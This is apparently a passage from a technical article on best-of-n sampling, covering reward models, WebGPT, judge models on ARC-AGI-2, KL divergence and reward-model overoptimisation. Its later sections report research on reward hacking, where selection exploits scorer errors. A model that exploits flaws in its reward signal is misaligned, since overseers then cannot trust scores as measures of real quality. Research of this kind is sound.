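The loss is 0.31 if A was one point ahead and 1.31 if it was one point behind. Training adjusts the network to raise A's score relative to B's, and the adjustment is larger when the prediction was further off. When training WebGPT's reward model, Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each answer, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

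The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would change nothing. If people compare only answers to the same question, training doesn't determine how scores for different questions relate. Relative scores are enough for best-of-n, which ranks candidates for a single prompt. But a reward model trained this way can't reliably show that all the candidates are bad, whereas a verifier can give every solution a probability near zero.

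In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used best-of-n with a reward model to summarise posts, treating it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They drew the candidates at temperature 0.7 from a model trained on example summaries. They trained their reward models on comparisons that included summaries from different models and human-written reference summaries. For evaluation, people also rated summaries on four aspects of quality, including coverage, where a 7 meant that the summary included all the important information and a 4 meant that it missed at least one important piece.

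### WebGPT

In WebGPT, best-of-n became the main method. The system answers open-ended questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a summary of the current state, including the question, part of the current page and its past actions, and responds with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Browsing ends after at most 100 actions in the evaluations, and the model then writes an answer from the question and the passages it has quoted.

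Nakano and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to imitate contractors who answered questions using the same browser. The models learned to predict the contractors' commands from about 6,200 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each.

The reward model was trained on about 16,000 of roughly 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. It started from the imitation model, with the last layer replaced to output a single number. Each comparison took a contractor about 10 minutes. Contractors marked how well the references supported each claim but did no independent research, so they judged support rather than truth. They also rated several other qualities, but training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equal. These verdicts were noisy, as pairs of contractors agreed only 73% of the time. The sample of people was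 also small, with the five most active contractors supplying about half of the project's data.

In the last stage, the system ran n complete browsing sessions for each question (4, 16 or 64) at temperature 0.8 and selected the answer that the reward model scored highest. With n = 64, a single question could take up to 6,400 browser actions. The main evaluations used best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and best-of-64 for the 175-billion-parameter model, because these combinations used computation efficiently. For a given amount of computation, it was generally worth sampling more than one answer, but not a very large number.

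For the largest system, Nakano and colleagues reported three comparisons, counting ties as half:

| The 175B best-of-64 system compared with | People preferred best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| Answers by the human demonstrators | 56% |
| The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| One answer from the 175B imitation model | 68% |

The Reddit comparison used new contractors with short instructions, and the researchers removed WebGPT's citations to make its answers look more like those from Reddit. The styles still differed, and people on Reddit may have wanted a simple, original explanation more than a well-sourced one. Nakano and colleagues therefore put more weight on the comparison with the demonstrators. A model that only imitates people would not normally beat them more than half the time, though it might by making fewer careless mistakes.

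Only the last row isolates the effect of selection, because both sides use the same imitation model. By the reward model's formula, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 points. They measured this with a second reward model trained on separate data, so the judge that selected the answers did not also grade them. If this trend continued, matching the effect of selection would take more than 50 times as many demonstrations, though the trend comes from a much smaller range of dataset sizes.

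WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to bring out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than the original GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, the best-of-64 system answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, quoting an unreliable source. A judge trained mainly on whether references support a claim may give such an answer a high score even though the references are bad.

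### Why did selection beat reinforcement learning?

Nakano and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They added a penalty for moving too far from the imitation model. People preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to the imitation model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64. If the preference formula applies to all three systems, people would prefer best-of-64 to the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time.

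Reinforcement learning needs a training run and then produces one answer per question, while best-of-64 needs no further training but runs 64 sessions for every question. Combining them gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes the answers less varied, so there is less to choose from.

In an explanation of the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI suggests that best-of-64 won "perhaps in part" because it browsed many more websites. This is plausible because search is unpredictable. If one session in twenty finds an especially useful page, 64 sessions have a 96% chance of including at least one that does. But each answer uses only the passages from its own session, so the additional browsing helps only if the reward model gives the highest score to an answer from a session that found such a page.

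Nakano and colleagues report that writing the answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward model scores than browsing did, even though it took far fewer steps. Suppose each stage contributes half of the variance between attempts at the same question, and that their contributions are independent and normally distributed. The gain from best-of-n is then proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Holding the browsing fixed would reduce the standard deviation to √0.5, or about 71%, of its original value, so writing 64 answers from one set of quotations would still give about 71% of the gain in score from 64 full attempts. This estimate is rough, because the reported variation may include differences between questions.

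Other evidence suggests that selection can help without browsing. The verifiers for GSM8K had no web access, and OpenAI says that even best-of-4 gave WebGPT a significant boost. Nakano and colleagues list other possible reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Best-of-n also has far fewer settings to tune.

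Browsing more websites probably helped, but the published results can't show how much. A direct test would compare 64 answers written from one browsing session with one answer from each of 64 sessions. The paper's comparison of training methods doesn't include this test.

### Judging steps and judging in words

The GSM8K verifiers gave a score after every token, but their training labels depended only on whether the final answer was correct. A step-level judge, often called a process reward model, is trained on a separate label for each step. If a solution reads "4 × 7 = 27, and 50 − 27 = 22", it would be labelled correct under the first method because 22 is the right answer, while step-level labels would mark both calculations as wrong.

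A program then has to combine the step scores into a score for the solution, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Multiplying penalises long solutions, just as adding up log probabilities does. A solution with 20 steps that each score 0.98 gets only 0.67. Step labels are also expensive if people write them. The alternative is to sample many continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer, but this makes the labels depend on the answer key again.

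Another kind of judge, usually a general language model given the task and the candidates in its prompt, writes out its assessment before it chooses. It relies on what it has already learned, so it needs no labelled examples for the particular task, and its explanation can identify where two candidates differ. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, cites earlier research which found that strong language models can agree well with human preferences but tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions in the prompt.

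Land, an independent researcher, tried several kinds of judge on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One judge scored each candidate by whether its reasoning was logically consistent. This worked badly, because a rule can fit all the examples, follow logically from them, and still be wrong for the new grid. Checking each step has the same limit, since the solver may choose the wrong rule and then make no mistakes in the later steps.

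### Twenty-nine attempts at a puzzle

Land's final system generates up to 29 candidates with three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from text prompts, ten from pictures of the grids, and eleven from asking a model to write a program that transforms the grids. If the early candidates agree strongly, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each receives all the candidates with their full reasoning in a single prompt, explains its assessment, and names a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the two grids with the most points become the two guesses the benchmark allows.

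This extends best-of-n. The candidates come from different base distributions, and a candidate's score depends on the others in the prompt, as it does in voting. The judges may also combine parts of several candidates into a new grid, so the system, unlike ordinary best-of-n, can return a grid that wasn't among the candidates.

On the benchmark's semi-private puzzles, which Land had not seen during development, the system solved 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. This was the highest verified score when the organisers announced it in February 2026, and GPT-5.2 Pro came next with 54.2% at $15.72. The more detailed results come from the public puzzles, which Land had used to tune the system. They contain 167 test grids:

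| How the two guesses were chosen | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common outputs | 120 (72%) |
| The judges, choosing among the candidates | 127 (76%) |
| The judges, with new grids allowed | 128 (77%) |
| A perfect choice among the candidates | 144 (86%) |

The judges thus solved seven more grids than voting would have, out of a possible 24. This gain is much smaller than the whole system's lead over GPT-5.2 Pro, so most of that lead probably came from having many varied candidates, although the two comparisons use different puzzles. The judges were still good value, at only 13% of the cost of the public run.

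On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, 8 agreed on another wrong grid, and only one was correct. The judges found that the candidates agreed on the main rule, which stamps a pattern onto the grid, but that the examples left open what happens at the edge. They used the two guesses to cover both possibilities, and so included the correct grid, which a majority vote would have missed.

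The judges failed to choose a correct candidate for 17 grids, so Land overstates the method's success in describing it as one that reliably recovers correct minority answers. In one puzzle, water flows downwards, and the test grid has walls that do not appear in the examples. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers because most candidates had used the simpler rule.

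Land did not test the judges on the grids alone, so it is unclear how much the written reasoning helped. Land also did not compare the judges with a trained reward model or measure whether three judges did better than one. All three judges saw the candidates in the same order, so any bias towards certain positions would have affected them all. Each headline score comes from a single run, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

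Land expected the lead over single models to shrink as the models improved, and it soon disappeared. ARC Prize's *Results*, the official table for the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, about four months after the announcement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3% in September, and by November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 94.2% and GPT-6.2 95.8%. The table does not specify which set of puzzles these scores come from, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much. When a model solves 95.8% of the puzzles by itself, a judge can add at most 4.2 points.

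## How far selection moves the output from the base distribution

In best-of-n sampling, if scores are continuous, so that no two draws tie, the winner's average rank and the output's distance from the base distribution can be calculated from n alone. Both are the same for every model, prompt and scorer, whereas gains on a benchmark depend on the task and the judge.

### The winner's quantile

A single draw is equally likely to land at any quantile, so 30% of draws land at or below quantile 0.3. The winner of n draws lands at or below quantile u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. With four draws, for example, the winner comes from the bottom half of the distribution only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

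The slope of this probability is the density of the winner's quantile:

density at u = n × u^(n−1)

A single draw has a density of 1 at every quantile, so the best-of-n density at quantile u, n·u^(n−1), is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a completion there. For n = 4, the factor is 4 at the top, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at quantile 0.1. Completions become more likely above about quantile 0.63 and less likely below it.

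Multiplying u by the density and integrating from 0 to 1 gives a mean quantile of n/(n+1). This is also the win rate, the chance that the winner scores higher than a fresh draw, because a winner at quantile u beats a fresh draw with probability u. The same result follows without calculus. If we draw n + 1 completions and set one aside, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The one set aside therefore beats all the others with probability 1/(n+1), and the best of the others beats it with probability n/(n+1).

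The last column below assumes that scores follow a normal distribution:

| n | Mean quantile, or win rate | Mean score of the winner, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 |

Raising n from 1 to 4 adds 30 points to the win rate, while raising it from 16 to 64 adds about 4. The win rate has to flatten because it can't exceed 100%. The mean score keeps rising because normally distributed scores have no maximum, but each fourfold increase in n adds less than the one before.

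These win rates are based on the same scorer that selected the output. WebGPT's reward model would score the best-of-64 answer higher than a single answer 98.5% of the time, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. Part of the difference is noise in people's judgements, and the rest comes from the reward model's errors.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a new distribution has moved from the base distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

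KL = average of log(new probability / base probability), over outputs drawn from the new distribution

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If a program picks at random from the top half of the base distribution, every output it can return is twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. More generally, as OpenAI points out, keeping only outputs from a set with base probability p gives a KL divergence of −log p. For the top 10%, that is 2.3 nats.

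For best-of-n, the ratio of new to base probability is the factor n × u^(n−1), and its logarithm is:

log n + (n − 1) × log u

The remaining step is to average log u over winners. The value of −log u exceeds some number t when u is below e^(−t), which for the winner has probability e^(−nt). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so the average of log u is −1/n. Substituting this gives:

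KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. For large n, it is almost one nat below log n, the value OpenAI notes one might guess because best-of-n is roughly like picking from the top 1/n of the distribution. The divergence is lower because the best sample often falls outside the top 1/n. With 64 draws, this happens more than a third of the time.

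People who adjust language models want a small KL divergence from the base model because it suggests that the model has kept most of its other abilities, but it is an imperfect guide. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports that the estimated KL divergence failed to reflect large changes in response length. Two distributions with the same KL divergence can also behave very differently. Because KL is an average, it does not limit how much more likely any particular output becomes, which is what a quantilizer bounds.

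### When completions repeat

OpenAI states the formula for distributions with no point masses, where no single output has positive probability. No language model meets this condition, because each text it can write has positive probability. This hardly matters for a page of prose but matters a lot for a one-word answer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that many papers had treated the formula as exact, and prove that it is only an upper bound. If every possible completion has a different score, best-of-n returns completion y with probability:

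(share of the base distribution scoring at or below y)^n − (share scoring strictly below y)^n

The extreme case is a model that always gives the same answer. Selection can't change anything, so the true KL divergence is 0 for every n, while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues use a model with two equally likely answers, one scoring higher than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence in nats is then:

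| n | Formula | Two equally likely answers | Only one possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the third column, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2. Once best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, more draws barely change the output distribution. In general, if the highest-scoring completion has base probability p, the KL divergence levels off at log(1/p). It can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case in which the three best outputs have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The KL divergence levels off once the draws reliably include the 1-in-10 output, and rises again when n is large enough for them to include the next.

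Ties also make the KL divergence smaller than the formula gives. Suppose the score is whether a program passes its tests, and the selection procedure breaks ties at random. On a problem that Codex solves in 17% of attempts, the KL divergence of best-of-100 is about 1.77 nats, compared with 3.62 from the formula. On a problem that it solves in 90% of attempts, the divergence is only 0.11 nats.

The formula is accurate if the same completion is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no completion has a probability above δ. For n = 64, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if the most probable completion has a probability of about one in a million or less. Many long answers easily meet this condition. But when Beirami and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the prompt "What is the capital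 of France?", the formula was far off at around 20 draws.

They also propose a better estimate, which uses the base probability ε of the completion that won. A simple version is:

log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε)

The numerator is the chance that a completion with probability ε appears at least once in n draws. For the model with only one answer, ε is 1 and the estimate is correctly 0. With two equally likely answers and many draws, it is log 2, which is also correct. But when ε is tiny, the estimate is log n, which is too high by (n − 1)/n. The full estimator combines this expression with the original formula so that it works for both large and tiny ε. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it is never below the true value. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated tests. A single estimate can still be misleading if a rare, high-scoring completion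 appears in some runs and not in others.

Repetition also lowers the win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is at most n/(n+1), and the model with two equally likely answers can never exceed 75%. Studies that plot reward or win rate against the formula's KL divergence have overstated how far best-of-n moved, so its trade-off is at least as good as their graphs show.

### One set of draws for every n

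To choose n, researchers need to know how output quality changes as n grows. The obvious method, running best-of-n many times for each value of n and grading the winners, is wasteful because each run uses n completions to produce one graded result.

OpenAI describes a cheaper method, which the WebGPT paper derives in an appendix. Draw N completions once, where N is at least as large as the largest n of interest. Then average the quality of the winner over every possible subset of n completions. There is no need to list the subsets. Rank the completions by score from 1 (worst) to N (best). The completion at rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 completions below it, so its weight in the average is:

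C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

As in the pass@k formula, C counts the possible choices. With four draws and n = 2, there are six pairs. From worst to best, the draws win 0, 1, 2 and 3 pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The four solutions about Maya's tickets can serve as an example. In order of score, they answer £28, £43, £23 and £22, and only the last is correct. Using 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

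| n | Weights, from lowest score to highest | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 50% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 75% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 100% |

Here the scorer put the correct solution first, so the results match the pass@k formula. That formula is a special case of this method with a perfect scorer. The general version works with any score and any separate measure of quality, such as WebGPT's second reward model.

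The estimate is right on average for every n, but it is less reliable when n is close to N. At n = N there is only one subset, so the 100% in the last row reflects a single run of best-of-4. In practice, researchers average over many prompts, which reduces the noise.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n has no setting for the KL divergence, which follows from the choice of n. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has one. Its training objective is:

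average score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the model closer to the base distribution. The distribution that maximises this objective has a known form:

new probability = base probability × e^(score/β) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-n and the ideal reinforcement learning solution therefore both multiply base probabilities by a factor that rises with the score, but best-of-n's factor depends only on the score's quantile. Suppose completion A is at quantile 0.9 and completion B is at the median. Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8, however far apart their scores are. With β = 1, the ideal reinforcement learning solution multiplies these odds by 2.7 if A scores one point more than B, and by 20 if it scores three points more.

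Reaching a large KL divergence with best-of-n takes many samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. For large n, the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so it would need e^11, or about 60,000, samples to reach 10 nats. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7.

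A larger KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean a better result. By the end of its training, WebGPT's largest reinforcement learning model had moved about 12 nats per episode from the imitation model. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.17 nats, yet it did better in the human comparisons. OpenAI found that best-of-n makes better use of a small KL budget, while reinforcement learning takes less computation when the budget is large.

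One plausible reason is that best-of-n changes the distribution only through the score. If two completions have nearly the same score, selection leaves their relative odds nearly unchanged. The ideal reinforcement learning solution has the same property, but actual training only approximates that solution and can also change the style, length or choice of topics in ways that add to the KL divergence without raising the score. Best-of-n also has the advantage of a known upper bound on its KL divergence. Gui and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has to estimate the KL divergence from samples, which is difficult for long texts, and that training may exploit errors in the estimate.

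### Is best-of-n the best use of a KL budget?

Gui and colleagues looked for the distribution with the highest win rate against the base distribution at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the mean quantile, so this is the reinforcement learning problem with each completion's quantile as its score. The solution multiplies the base probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger KL budget allows a larger c. Best-of-n's factor is proportional to u^(n−1), which is a different curve but gives almost the same win rate:

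| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. The proof assumes continuous scores, though Gui and colleagues show that the error is negligible if every completion has a low probability. It also assumes that the score used for selection determines which output wins. The result therefore concerns how efficiently best-of-n optimizes a score, not whether the score is a good one.

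Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with strict rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until a completion's score reaches a threshold. If a draw passes with probability w, the threshold method has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At best-of-4's KL divergence of 0.64 nats, the threshold method wins about 74% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4, so best-of-n is better when KL divergence is the main constraint. If both methods use four draws on average, the threshold method wins 87.5% of the time, so it is better when computation is the main constraint, though its KL divergence rises to 1.39 nats.

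The answer also changes somewhat if the goal is a high average score instead of a high win rate. For normally distributed scores, the ideal reinforcement learning solution shifts the distribution upwards, and a shift of s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats from the base distribution. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the ideal solution raises the average score by 1.13 standard deviations, while best-of-4 raises it by 1.03. At the KL divergence of best-of-64, the ideal solution raises it by 2.52 and best-of-64 by 2.34. Best-of-n achieves 91% to 93% of the possible gain in these cases.

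*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that the improvement in expected true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the improvement therefore takes about four times the KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 draws scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and the best of 32 scores 2.07 above it, with 2.50 nats.

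The choice of goal matters even more when the scorer makes mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a scorer's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on a random pair of completions. They prove that if this error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is optimal for the true win rate, both in the quality it achieves and in the number of samples it needs. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they used average true reward as the goal and measured the scorer's accuracy by the squared error of its scores.

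The two results are compatible. Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is the more natural goal when people only compare pairs of answers, because such comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much. This is reasonable for choosing between summaries, but less so if a few answers are disastrous, since a loss lowers the win rate by the same amount whether the answer is slightly worse or terrible. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward.

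### Long outputs

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, asked whether best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning produce the same distribution, which is a stronger requirement than similar win rates. They proved that the two become equivalent in a certain sense as the output gets longer. The proof uses a very simple model, which draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, ignoring the tokens before it. The score of the text is the sum of separate scores for its tokens. The number of draws also has to grow exponentially with length:

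n = e^(mδ)

Here δ is the KL budget per token. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length m, approaches zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than m.

Even in this model, the two methods don't produce identical texts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a text has two tokens, and the highest-scoring token has a base probability of 20%. Best-of-2 produces that token 33% of the time in each position. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11% of the time, but it does so only 8% of the time. Best-of-2 chooses the text with the higher total score, so one very good token can be enough for a text to be selected. The ideal reinforcement learning solution, by contrast, keeps the tokens independent.

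The required n grows exponentially with text length, which limits what the theorem implies for real systems. With 0.05 nats allowed per token, a 200-token text needs about 22,000 draws, and a 400-token text needs 485 million. The numerical results are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues generated random base distributions and scores over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and found that the KL divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

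Real language models choose each token based on earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theorem to models whose tokens each depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, provided the score is still a sum of local scores. This covers scores such as a penalty for repeated words, but not a verifier's verdict on a whole proof, which may depend on how the first line relates to the last. The number of draws must still grow exponentially with length.

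They also show that, for an output generated in a single step, best-of-n matches ideal reinforcement learning exactly only if the score is a constant plus a multiple of log u. This is because best-of-n multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to u^(n−1), and ideal reinforcement learning by one proportional to e^(score/β). The condition means that the score has a maximum and that the amounts by which draws fall short of it follow an exponential distribution. Normally distributed scores don't satisfy this, which is why best-of-n fell somewhat short of the possible gain in average score.

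An exact match also requires continuous scores, so it is impossible for a language model with a finite vocabulary. But the difference can be tiny. When Balasundaram and Rameshwar applied the matching score to d equally likely outputs, the KL divergence between the two methods shrank in proportion to 1/d². With 10 draws and 100 possible outputs, their formula gives a divergence of about 0.00002 nats.

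## What happens when the score is an imperfect measure

The win rates and KL divergences of best-of-n measure how strongly it selects for the score, but users want true quality, for which the score is only a proxy. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimisation occurs when selection on the proxy is so strong that true quality falls. With the GSM8K verifier, for example, accuracy fell after 400 samples. Whether an imperfect score leads to overoptimisation depends largely on how its errors are distributed.

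### Normally distributed errors

Suppose a completion's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score is √2 times as far above average as it would be without errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that lead is real:

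expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Quality and score are both measured from their averages. Quality and scoring error have equal variances, so on average half of the winner's lead in score reflects higher quality. The winner's true quality is therefore, on average, 1/√2 of what a perfect scorer would achieve with the same number of draws. With 64 draws, the winner's score averages 3.31 above the mean and its true quality averages 1.66 above the mean. A perfect scorer would need only about 13 draws to do as well.

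Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. With errors like these, the selected sample's score overstates its quality, but its true quality still rises with every increase in n. If the errors had three times the standard deviation of true quality, the selected sample would get 32% of the gain from perfect selection.

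### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose that the error exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². One completion in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Distributions like this, in which extreme values are not very rare, are called heavy-tailed. True quality still follows a standard normal distribution, so it almost never exceeds 4. The average true quality of the winner is then:

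| n | Perfect score | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.03 |

In the last column, quality peaks at about n = 8 and then falls back towards the average of a single draw. Among 10,000 completions, the largest error is typically around 100, so the completion with that error gets the highest score regardless of its quality.

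Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for a whole class of distributions. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The error and true quality are independent.
- True quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as one error does, which means that a huge sum almost always comes from one huge error.
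- True quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power p above 1, t^p × P(quality > t) / P(error > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Under the theorem's conditions, the average true quality of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. The theorem is about thresholds, but best-of-n behaves similarly as n grows, because the winner's score eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. A companion theorem covers errors that have very light tails, such as normal errors, and are independent of true quality. If true quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold then raises average true quality without limit.

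A small KL divergence does not prevent a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed errors. In the example above, a policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. This would add about 20 points to the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, while true quality stayed the same. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 would add just as much at 0.0002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the score is heavy-tailed with a finite average, but they don't claim that reinforcement learning would usually find them.

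Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about these two models, but the search may have missed better strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also concede that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

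They suggest bounding the score as one way to prevent the problem in reinforcement learning. Rescaling the existing scores to a range such as 0 to 1 would not change which completion best-of-n picks, because the completions would stay in the same order.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking true quality over many values of n would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n then selected answers using a proxy model, and the gold model scored the selected answers. The answers came from GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, most of them from one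 with 1.2 billion parameters.

As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000. It then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, which makes it much more convincing than a formula fitted after the fact.

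The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.90 at n = 16. It peaks at 1.00 near n = 150, is still 0.95 at n = 1,000, falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000, and reaches zero near n = 24 million. In this example, choosing an n several times too large wastes computation but reduces the gain only slightly.

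Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under strong selection. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxy models of every size barely beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones clearly helped. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

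For reinforcement learning, the best fit was a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

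"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold scores mainly to selection picking answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall by itself, because it only slows the gain in gold scores.

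In one printed example, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A single question is noisy evidence, but this one shows that the gold model also makes errors. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, and doesn't include the larger one's additional departures from human judgement.

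### Tests that pass wrong programs

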